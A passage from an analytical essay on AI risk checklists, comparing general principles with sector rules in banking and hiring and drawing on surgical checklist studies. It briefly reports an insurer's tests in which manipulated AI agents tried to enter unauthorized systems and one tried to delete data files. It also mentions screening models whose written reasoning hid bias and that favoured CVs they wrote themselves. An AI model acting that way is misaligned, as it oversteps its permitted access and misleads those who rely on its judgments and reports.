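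The case studies provide the detail. In one, a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to enter unauthorized systems, and one agent tried to delete data files. Another insurer could turn that into a test of its own agents within a week. The final practices are voluntary, which gives firms flexibility but leaves the most useful material optional.

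### What American regulators removed

American bank regulators had much more specific guidance until this year. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on managing model risk, a subject British banking supervisors covered in 2023. *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a memo from the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, compares the 2011 text with its replacement. The 2011 text called for banks to review or validate every model at least once a year, for boards or their delegates to review the policies annually, and for banks to have contingency plans in case a supplier's model became unavailable.

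On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, still goes further than most AI principles on some points. Banks should monitor whether a model performs as expected when products, clients or market conditions change, and compare its outputs with real outcomes. The people who challenge a model should have the expertise to judge it, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get it changed. Many ethics staff at technology companies lacked that standing.

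The agencies also recommend looking at risk across all of a bank's models, including their reliance on common data, assumptions or methods. This is close to the shared-model failure, but it applies only within a single bank. It would cover five models inside one bank that depend on the same flawed credit records, but not one model used by five banks.

The new guidance does not set a fixed schedule for validation or explicitly call for contingency plans for suppliers' models. NIST's framework, which applies to every industry, does include planning for a supplier's failure, so it is now more specific than the banking guidance on this point. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models, and the replacement has no section on credit scoring.

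The most important omission is in a footnote, where the agencies leave generative and agentic AI out of scope because they consider such models "novel and rapidly evolving". The FSB's June report describes a medium-sized commercial bank that uses generative AI to extract figures from small businesses' financial documents and draft an account of each application for the staff who approve loans. A preliminary proposal now takes 15 minutes instead of more than a day. The FSB puts the accuracy of the extracted figures at over 80%, so as many as one in five could be wrong. If a large American bank used this tool alongside an older machine learning model that scores applicants, the guidance would cover the scoring model but not the tool that supplied figures to the loan officers.

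Banks are still supposed to choose suitable controls for such tools under their general risk management. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that this leaves bankers to sort out many concerns, especially about agents. The agencies planned to ask the public for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. In July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

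Enforcement is weaker too, at least on paper. According to the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), failing to follow the guidance won't by itself lead to criticism from supervisors, though they can still act if poor management of models breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe. The 2011 text was also formally non-binding, but Sullivan & Cromwell's lawyers point out that its references to "supervisory expectations" left banks unsure what would happen if they departed from it. People who put enforcement first might think this uncertainty was part of the reason banks complied.

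### From NIST's framework to 230 control objectives

Two months before the agencies narrowed their guidance, the US Treasury released a much longer text, the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework. It came out on 19 February 2026, and more than 100 financial institutions helped develop it, according to Lowenstein Sandler's guide, *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*. It keeps NIST's four functions and adds controls for finance under each (Illinois Lawyer Now, 2026). Cooley says a firm first answers a questionnaire about how far it has adopted AI. The framework then sorts its 230 controls by stage of adoption, so a firm that is just beginning doesn't have to start with all of them.

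This is a real adaptation, and a deeper one than the FSB's list. It averages about three control objectives for each of NIST's 72 subcategories, covering governance, data, model development, validation, monitoring, suppliers and consumer protection. Most of those headings were already in NIST's framework, so nominal coverage has changed little. Consumer protection has the clearest connection to finance, and the questionnaire is a sensible addition for small firms.

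The number of objectives is a weaker guide to operational coverage. To make NIST's fairness subcategory, Measure 2.11, useful for lending, a writer would have to add comparisons specific to lending, such as the interest rates of applicants who are equally able to repay. Splitting Measure 2.11 into one objective for choosing fairness metrics and another for reviewing them would raise the count without helping the lender choose the right comparison. If each firm completes its objectives separately, no number of them would reveal the 1,000 people whom three lenders refused.

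The framework is already out of date in one respect. KPMG lists the 2011 model risk guidance among its references, and the agencies replaced that guidance eight weeks after the framework came out. KPMG's list also includes NIST's generative AI profile, a descendant of the general framework. Banks can find more written guidance on generative AI in that profile than in their own supervisors' text on models, because the regulators deliberately left out the newest systems. Critics of general principles usually expect the sector's rules to be more complete.

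### Missing incident records

Finance has no public equivalent of the FDA's database of device reports. Many authorities collect reports of cyber incidents, some of which involve AI, but the FSB found that authorities can struggle to identify those cases. Fewer than half of the authorities it surveyed collect data on AI at least once a year.

Company filings don't fill the gap. Oxford Economics' *Measuring AI Incidents and Impacts in the US Financial Sector* (2026) reviewed recent filings by American financial firms and earlier research, and reported growing concern about AI risk and a lack of transparency about incidents. Oxford Economics, a consultancy, produced the study with HCLTech, which sells AI services. Both could gain from demand for better measurement, and the study proposes their own framework for measuring incidents. The finding is still plausible, since firms write these filings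 for investors and much of the wording about AI risk is generic. But a filing that mentions no incidents could come from a firm that had none, didn't notice them, or judged them too small to matter to shareholders.

Lawsuits may become a better source. American Banker cites research by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT that found American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. That count isn't limited to finance, and it starts before ChatGPT existed, so a very large percentage increase was almost inevitable.

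The FSB suggests that authorities could also count the faults supervisors find in how firms manage their AI models, ideally by type. These counts would probably capture more faulty credit models than news reports do, because examiners see problems that banks fix quietly. The public would learn of these problems only if authorities published the figures. The counts would still miss the case of the three lenders, since an examiner at each bank would find an ordinary model with an ordinary error rate.

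## Hiring: how AI fails there and what general principles catch

American lenders have to tell applicants the main reasons they were refused, but employers rarely have to explain a rejection. A job applicant who hears nothing may not know whether a person or a program read the application. Few of these applicants can report an AI incident, so most of the evidence on hiring software comes from outsiders' experiments, one city's audit law and a lawsuit that began in 2023.

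### Stand-ins for protected traits

Employers can't lawfully reject people for their sex or race, but a program can discriminate indirectly, through CV details that tend to go with those traits. In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The tool had learned from ten years of applications, most of them from men. Amazon's engineers made it ignore particular words, but couldn't be sure it wouldn't discriminate through others.

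Language models pick up similar clues. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks had several leading models screen CVs. In earlier, simplified tests, an instruction not to discriminate had seemed to remove the bias. When Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. The models could infer a candidate's group from clues as slight as a college, and their written reasoning showed no sign of the bias.

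A year earlier, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan had found nearly the opposite. The models they tested, which match CVs to job descriptions, preferred CVs with white-associated names in 85% of cases and those with female-associated names in only 11%. Both results could be right, since the models and tasks were different, and newer models may behave differently. An employer therefore can't learn from a published study whether its own tool is biased, or in which direction.

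A recruiter who reads "ensure the system is fair" might only check that sex and race aren't among the inputs. A more useful instruction would be to alter the names and colleges on a batch of real CVs and see whether the scores change.

### Unreliable and irrelevant scores

People who design employment tests distinguish reliability from validity. A reliable test gives the same person much the same score each time, while a valid test measures what its makers claim and, in hiring, predicts job performance. Height, for example, can be measured very reliably but would be useless for choosing accountants.

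The journalist Hilke Schellmann found that an automated phone interview gave "English competency" scores to a candidate who spoke only German or Chinese. She also worked on an audit of Humantic AI and Crystal, two programs that infer personality from a CV or a social media profile. In *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) ran the CVs and profiles of 94 graduate students through the programs and checked whether the scores changed when nothing relevant to the job had. They wanted a correlation of at least 0.90 between two versions of a score, a common minimum for tests used to make decisions about individuals.

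Crystal's scores for two of its four traits were not consistent enough when the researchers submitted the same CV as a PDF and as plain text. The PDF roughly doubled the "steadiness" score for two people and halved it for two others. Scores from a person's CV and LinkedIn profile agreed much less, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.53. Humantic AI's scores were consistent across file formats, but adding a LinkedIn link to a CV changed them greatly. The researchers ran those two versions four months apart, so updates to the program might explain some of the change. They could also change a LinkedIn profile's score by submitting a CV that linked to it and contained the words "sneaky" and "adversarial".

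Low reliability limits validity. If two equally good versions of a score have a correlation of *r*, the score's correlation with job performance, or with anything else, can't be higher than the square root of *r*:

highest possible validity = √*r*

For Crystal's "dominance" score, the correlation between CV and LinkedIn versions was 0.233, so the ceiling on its validity is about 0.48, though the true figure could be zero. Instability alone doesn't prove a test worthless, because respected methods such as structured interviews often have a validity of about 0.4, which is below that ceiling. Finding out whether Crystal's scores were useful would require comparing them with job performance, which the audit didn't do. There was already reason for doubt, because both programs report scores on DiSC, an older personality test whose publisher warns against using it to screen applicants.

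The audit covered only the 2020 and 2021 versions of two products and students from one university, but screening with newer models has produced a similar fault. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang, 2025) found that language models prefer CVs they wrote themselves. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who had used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own CVs.

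Hardly anyone writing a hiring checklist in 2021 would have thought of that. A sector list whose only check was to compare PDFs with plain text would have missed it, while a general question such as "does the score change when something irrelevant changes?" covers both faults. Defenders of common principles could fairly cite this, although a recruiter still has to know what is irrelevant to the job.

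### Rejection without notice or reason

Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023. He says its screening software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*). In May 2025 the judge, Rita Lin, provisionally allowed other applicants to join an age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 did. In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

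The plaintiffs also want to sue on behalf of a much larger class, alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed the larger class and asked the judge to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

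Workday argues that there is "no evidence" its AI features ever scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 applicants. It may be right, but applicants would have little way of getting such evidence. According to Workday, the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. That could mean the features made little difference, or that applicants can't tell from a rejection what caused it.

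The case also shows how hard it is to check for bias afterwards. The plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data from Workday contained no ages. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, so a fault in it could affect the same applicant at several employers, as with the three lenders that share a model. Workday replies that each customer chooses and configures the features, and that recruiters make the decisions.

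An employer could satisfy a general transparency principle by publishing a page about its use of AI and still leave Mobley unable to find out whether a program had rejected him. A useful checklist would require the employer to record which applications the software scored and tell those applicants.

### New York City's impact ratio

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to programs that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in hiring or promotion. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor test it every year, post a summary of the results, and notify candidates who live in the city.

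The audit's main calculation, set out in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate for a group / selection rate for the most selected group

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and a program advances 60 of the men and 36 of the women. The selection rates are 30% and 18%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.6, well below the 0.8 threshold in the four-fifths rule of thumb.

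A lottery that also advanced 96 people would usually pass. On average it would pick 48 men and 48 women, for a ratio of 1. With 400 applicants, chance would push the ratio for one sex below 0.8 about one time in five, but with 4,000 this would almost never happen.

In one of the department's own examples, an audit of a program that scores applicants for "culture fit" calculates ratios by sex and race, including 0.33 for Asian women. Nothing in the example requires anyone to check whether "culture fit" predicts job performance. The department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that the law also requires no specific response to an audit's results, such as the 0.33, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

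Hiring's most basic failure is a test that doesn't measure ability. The general NIST framework covers this with an item on showing that a system is valid and reliable. Local Law 144 was written for hiring but doesn't address it, so a sector-specific law can miss a failure that critics of general principles would expect it to catch.

The ratio can also be misleading about bias. For programs that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, the ratio is 1. But if the ten highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those ten, no woman gets an interview.

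Missing data can also hide ratios below 0.8. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months, and 83% lacked the sex or race of some applicants. Suppose 60 of 200 men and 54 of 200 women advance, for a ratio of 0.9, and another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women whom the program rejected, the women's rate would be 54 / 250, or 21.6%, and the ratio would be 0.72. Under this worst-case assumption, 70% of the ratios they could check could have been below 0.8. If the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the figure was 28%.

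About one in six of the audit reports used test data instead of real applicants' results, which the city allows when there is too little real data. Some auditors generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so readers could learn nothing about the tool from those audits.

The audits cover only sex and race. Even a flawless one would not have detected the age discrimination alleged against Workday.

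### Who complied

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students look for audits and notices from 391 employers, about five months after enforcement began. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Some of the 391 weren't hiring in the city at the time. Consumer Reports' *NYC Algorithmic Transparency Law is Falling Short of Its Goals* reports 14 audits and 12 notices among the 267 that were, and those rates are hardly better.

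These figures don't prove that the other employers broke the law. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers a program, and it does only if they rely on the program's output alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or let it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same program and only one would need an audit. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer should have had one. An employer also has a motive not to publish an audit, since a bad ratio could help someone sue for discrimination.

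That motive might explain why the early results looked so good. In the 13 different audit reports that Wright and colleagues found, 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later collected more audits and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. Both figures can be true because an audit can contain dozens of ratios, and a single low one is enough to include it in the 53%.

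In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a critical report on New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law. City officials had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The staff also tested the city's hotline, and 75% of their calls about hiring software never reached the right department. The low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that applicants were satisfied.

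The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, but it declined to look for violations beyond those that people complain about. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting Group, conducts many of these bias audits, so stricter enforcement could bring it business. The department has since gained money, staff and a more aggressive commissioner, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now.

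This record is a strong example for people who put enforcement first, and posting an audit that nobody examines comes close to the symbolic compliance that Edelman described. But stricter enforcement would mostly produce more impact ratios, and inspectors could not use those to detect an employer that hired at random.

### State laws in 2026

Several states have chosen other approaches. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has banned discriminatory uses (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Connecticut's SB 5, in effect since 1 October, bars employers from using AI as a defence against a discrimination claim (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). California's civil rights rules on automated hiring decisions took effect in October 2025.

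Colorado's law was more ambitious. It would require employers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and to assess the risks of their systems. The legislature postponed it from February to 30 June 2026, and a state working group drafted an overhaul, according to *Navigating the New Landscape* (2026).

Notice laws address part of Mobley's problem, because an applicant who knows that software scored her can ask about it, but she still may not learn why the employer rejected her. None of the Illinois and Connecticut provisions described here would require an employer to show that a score predicts job performance.

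### Older rules on employment tests

American law dealt with bad employment tests long before hiring software. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma and passing scores on general tests for jobs where neither had a proven connection to performance. The requirements excluded many more Black than white applicants. In 1978, federal agencies turned the principle into detailed guidelines, which are the source of the four-fifths rule.

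The guidelines described three ways to show that a test is valid. An employer could compare scores with measures of job performance, show that the test samples the work itself, as a typing test does for a typist, or show that it measures a trait that matters for the job. A call centre could give its screening program's test to 200 current staff and compare their scores with the share of callers' problems they solve. If the best and worst staff scored alike, the centre would have good reason to doubt the program.

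The table compares what the NIST framework, Local Law 144 and the 1978 guidelines offer on each failure.

| Failure | NIST framework | Local Law 144 | 1978 testing guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in for a protected trait | Names bias, but not which groups or rates to compare | Compare selection rates by sex and race | Compare selection rates, and justify a test that creates a gap |
| Score doesn't measure job ability | Show that the system is valid | Nothing | Three kinds of validity study, if there is a gap |
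| Score changes with file format | Show that the system is reliable | Nothing | Estimate reliability where feasible, in some studies |
| Rejection without notice or reason | Names transparency, but not what to tell an applicant | Notice of the tool and what it assesses, but no reason | No duty to explain a rejection |

The guidelines offer by far the best operational coverage of validity, but they required a validity study only when a test produced unequal selection rates. New York State's rule works the same way. According to the law firm Schwartz & Perry, a worker must first show that a policy disproportionately affects one group, and only then does the employer have to show that the policy is job-related. An employer that hired by lottery would never have to show that its method was job-related. This makes sense for a law against discrimination, but it leaves applicants unprotected against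 a test that is equally arbitrary towards everyone.

Federal enforcement has also weakened. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to discrimination cases based on unequal effects without proof of intent, though private plaintiffs such as Mobley can still sue.

Validity is hard to establish even for an employer that wants to test it. Like a lender, an employer never sees how the people it rejected would have done, and supervisors' ratings can carry the same bias as the old hiring decisions. A good hiring checklist would still combine the general framework's validity requirement, which applies even when there is no gap between groups, with the guidelines' methods for testing it. Its validity item might read "compare the scores with a measure of performance in this job, even if every group passes at the same rate".

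## Whether adapting a checklist to its setting changes results

A recruiter can act more easily on "compare the scores with a measure of performance in this job" than on "ensure the system is valid". But she may ignore the specific instruction or carry it out badly, so comparing the wording of checklists can't show whether a tailored one prevents more harm than a general one. Little AI research has addressed this question. Surgery offers better evidence, because thousands of hospitals adopted similar checklists and researchers counted deaths before and afterwards.

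### The surgical safety checklist

The World Health Organization (WHO) checklist has 19 items. The surgical team goes through them aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, staff confirm that the patient has received any necessary antibiotics within the past hour and that the sponge count is complete. The WHO meant the list for hospitals everywhere, but it covers only surgery, and staff can settle most items by looking or asking. The checklist is therefore much closer to the detailed lists that sector critics want than to a set of AI principles.

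Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a surgical checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to rural Tanzania, and the death rate nearly halved. The Canadian province of Ontario later made its hospitals report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with the three months after, and found almost no change in the death rate.

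| | Eight-hospital study | Ontario study |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101, nearly all that do surgery in the province |
| Patients or operations, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths, before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications, before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |
| Day cases | About 10% | About 61% |
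| Who recorded use of the checklist | Trained data collectors and surgical teams | The hospitals themselves |

The small fall in Ontario's death rate could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 20% cut in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so the study rules out a near-halving of deaths but not a modest benefit. If the fall was real, there were about 64 fewer deaths in three months.

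### Why the two studies disagree

Ontario's patients were at lower risk to begin with, since most went home the same day. That can't be the whole explanation, because deaths among patients who stayed in hospital fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%.

Besides giving the eight hospitals a checklist, the researchers told each local team where its care was falling short, supplied training materials and visited in person. Management had to support the project, and each hospital had a full-time data collector. Staff may have worked more carefully because they knew they were being watched (the Hawthorne effect). Neither study had a comparison group of hospitals that went without the checklist over the same period. A 2015 randomised trial by Arvid Haugen and colleagues in two Norwegian hospitals did find fewer complications with the checklist.

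Ontario's hospitals may not have used the checklist as much as they reported. They put compliance at 98% or more after June 2010. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* reports doubts about such figures from Lucian Leape, the Harvard patient safety expert who wrote the editorial accompanying the study. In one Dutch hospital, staff fully completed the checklist for only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. The odds of death fell by 77% for patients whose teams completed it, but didn't fall when teams completed only part of it. Some of that gap must come from selection, because a team rushing to save a dying patient may skip the list.

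Local adaptation might also explain some of the difference. Each of the eight hospitals translated the checklist if necessary and fitted it into its own routine. Of the 92 Ontario hospitals that gave the researchers a copy of their checklist, 79 used a version from the Canadian Patient Safety Institute, nine had written their own and four used the WHO's. The effect didn't vary substantially with the type of list, which is mild evidence that customised wording made little difference. But with only nine customised lists, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. A hospital can also keep the standard wording but change who reads the list aloud and when, which a comparison of versions wouldn't capture.

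At one of the eight hospitals, the complication rate fell from 21.4% to 5.5%, mostly because wound infections became much rarer. The share of patients who received antibiotics correctly rose from 30% to 96%. Yet staff there did not complete all six tracked safety steps for any patient, before or after the checklist arrived. The hospital apparently gained most from one concrete item, the same in every country, about something it had been neglecting. Hospitals had to work out for themselves how to follow that item, and three of the eight had to move the giving of antibiotics from the wards, where delays were common, to the operating room.

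*Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* describes a version of the WHO checklist adapted for heart operations and associates its use with 62% lower mortality. But the study was retrospective and didn't compare the adapted list with the original on similar patients, so it is stronger evidence for using a checklist than for tailoring one.

### AI checklists that users adapt

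*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) recounts that aircraft manufacturers often wrote airlines' checklists, and that airlines seldom customised them. Pilots skipped items, or bundled several together, when they thought other checks made them redundant, and so missed critical actions. After a series of crashes in the 1980s, researchers recommended letting airlines customise their checklists.

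Madaio and colleagues developed a fairness checklist for AI with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. The researchers drafted items for six stages of a system's life, from first idea to updates after launch. In workshops, participants marked which items would be easy or difficult for their teams and suggested changes. The practitioners thought a checklist could replace improvised efforts and give more authority to individuals pushing for fairness, but only if it suited their teams' existing work and their employers supported it. The researchers offered the final checklist as an example for each team to customise. The study didn't test whether using it made systems fairer.

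Four years later, in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied how 13 practitioners from seven organisations adapted the fairness checklist to their own products. Adapting it helped them develop a shared language about fairness, but it also created extra work and raised the question of who was responsible for it. A company that asks its staff to tailor a general list may therefore need to give somebody the time and authority to do so.

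Jafari Meimandi and colleagues, from Stanford and the luxury group LVMH, studied a much larger company where this stayed unclear, a multinational with more than 50 business units in industries including retail and hospitality. Head office issued a charter of AI principles and left each unit to work out how to follow it. The company was trying, within one organisation, the specification of principles that defenders of common principles recommend.

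Some units measured fairness when they evaluated a model, while others measured only performance. Teams had tools for measuring fairness but often couldn't tell which metric mattered for a particular use. When a system failed, the unit might deal with it without telling the others. The researchers propose that head office set minimum standards and supply shared tools, and that the units adapt them and report incidents back. This seems sensible, but nobody has tested it against the alternatives. The study relied on interviews and documents, without access to the systems' code or data, so it can't show whether units that adapted the charter carefully had fewer failures.

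### Past incidents in place of a list

Instead of a checklist, a team could read about failures of similar systems. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, built a tool that picks out relevant incidents for a new product from 2,034 cases in the AIAAIC repository. It first describes the product and each incident by eight features, such as the type of technology, the industry and the kind of output. It then calculates a score:

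relevance = σ(weights of the matching features + text weight × text similarity + constant)

The function σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. A match on type of technology adds 1.178 to the total, a match on industry adds 1.058, and a match on how people interact with the product adds only 0.489. The large weight on industry fits the sector critics' view. But the tool learned its weights from relevance ratings generated by the language model GPT-4o, so they reflect that model's judgments and not the causes of real failures.

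The researchers tested the tool on 50 products that weren't in its training data. For each product, they compared the tool's top five incidents with the top five from a simpler method that matched only the wording of the descriptions. GPT-4o, which wasn't told which method had produced which incident, chose the tool's in 212 of 246 pairs (86.2%). The figure was 85.3% for 150 products from the following 20 months.

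These figures are less impressive than they look. GPT-4o both rated the training examples and judged the test, so the results may partly reflect its consistency with its own ratings. A human rater agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of 50 sampled pairs, which is some reassurance. The simpler method was also a weak baseline. For an email marketing service, for example, it chose a case in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous physical challenge to a user, while the tool chose one in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails.

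The tool sometimes found useful cases outside the product's own industry. For a digital wallet that stores receipts, it selected an incident in which users of the chatbot service Character.AI could see other people's private conversations and account details. A list limited to payment failures might have omitted this incident, so defenders of common principles can fairly cite it.

Tang and colleagues also asked 21 people with AI experience to plan a risk assessment for a product, use the tool, and revise their plans. Participants rated the revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness and clarity. But there was no control group, and people who spend an hour or two on a plan will probably rate their second draft higher whatever they read in between. Participants' comments led the researchers to add 13 features, such as the vulnerable groups affected and the safeguards already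 in place. GPT-4o then preferred the expanded tool's choices in 91.4% of pairs, but it was applying revised criteria based on the same comments. Throughout, the judges assessed whether an incident seemed relevant, and nobody checked whether the product later failed in that way.

### Responses to past failures

*When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) records what organisations did after an incident but not whether it helped, so a checklist writer can't use it to learn which remedies work. Language models extracted the responses from 6,893 news texts and sorted them into 32 types. One article, for example, reported that YouTube had removed more than 50 channels after disturbing videos appeared in its app for children. The study doesn't follow up on whether children saw fewer such videos afterwards.

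The study is more useful as a check on what existing guidance leaves out. The researchers started from a list of response types that others had compiled from 13 published frameworks, and about 40% of the labels they assigned to real responses belonged to types missing from that list. Many of these involved switching off a feature, going to court or paying compensation. Denying responsibility also counted as a response. A lawsuit against an organisation is not a step it can put on its own checklist, but "decide who can switch this feature off, and how quickly" would be a good item in any industry.

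### The costs of tailoring

Even if tailored lists work better, separate lists can leave gaps between them. Suppose an employer buys software that predicts which staff will soon need sick leave. A hospital's checklist would cover health predictions but wouldn't apply to the employer, while a recruiter's checklist might cover only hiring. A general list would at least apply to this case, which is one reason to keep a common base under the specialised lists.

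Separate lists also duplicate work. For example, hospitals, banks and recruiters would each have to write an item on what to do when a supplier changes its model, and a lesson one of them learns might never reach the others. Longer lists are harder to use, too. According to Harvard School of Public Health's *hospital sites demonstrate surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications*, medical checklists must be short, extremely simple and carefully tested in the real world. The finance sector's 230 control objectives are not a short list, although a firm just starting with AI doesn't have to use them all.

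The more exactly a checklist describes today's systems, the sooner it goes out of date. Tang and colleagues classed 1% of the product listings they collected from the period up to October 2024 as autonomous agents, and 18% of those from the following 20 months, though the two collections may not be strictly comparable. A 2023 checklist that covered only the accuracy of a chatbot's answers would be of little use to a firm whose software now sends payments, but the general question "what can this system do without asking anyone?" would still apply.

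An industry that writes its own checklist may shape it to suit itself. The financial institutions that helped to develop their sector's control objectives know better than most outsiders how credit models go wrong. But they also have a reason to leave out comparisons that would embarrass them, such as the interest rates that equally reliable borrowers pay in different neighbourhoods. That incentive is a reason for caution, not evidence that they left anything out. Consumer groups or regulators could review a draft and add missing comparisons, though this would slow the writing.

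### The missing experiment

An experiment could measure how well different documents help people foresee failures. Researchers would choose AI systems whose faults investigators established after launch, and give reviewers only the information available before launch. They would also randomly give each reviewer a general checklist, a sector-specific checklist, a file of past incidents or no document. Each reviewer would write down up to five likely failures and how to test for each. Without the limit, a long checklist could score better just by prompting more guesses.

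Judges who didn't know which group each reviewer was in would then compare the predictions with what happened. For the hospital's patient-ranking tool, "the system may be biased" would score nothing, but "It will miss more ill patients in group B, so compare missed cases" would score because it identifies a specific fault and a way to test for it. The score would therefore measure operational as well as nominal coverage.

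The experiment would need more people than most studies in this field. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of reviewers per group for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

reviewers per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation / difference)²

If reviewers' scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 failures, detecting a difference of one failure would take 36 people per group (16 × 1.5²), and detecting a difference of half a failure would take 144.

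Choosing the systems would be the hardest part. Famous failures are unsuitable because reviewers may have heard of them, and any AI model they use may have been trained on reports of them. Researchers could instead use systems that are about to launch, seal the predictions and wait. But they couldn't ethically keep quiet about a serious danger, and a fault fixed after a warning wouldn't appear in the results. They could avoid most of these problems by using validation studies like the one that exposed the sepsis alarm's faults, but unpublicised and of less well-known tools.

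Parts of this experiment have been done. Nahar and colleagues probably came closest. They showed practitioners plain or vivid stories of possible harm, compared groups, and counted the harms participants could imagine, whether or not the system ever caused them. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness* (2023) describes a class of students who answered surveys before and after exploring past incidents. The students found the database useful, and it may have shifted their thinking towards safety, but the study covered one class at one institution and recorded opinions instead of predictions. None of this work, including the RiskLens study, scored reviewers on predicting failures that later occurred.
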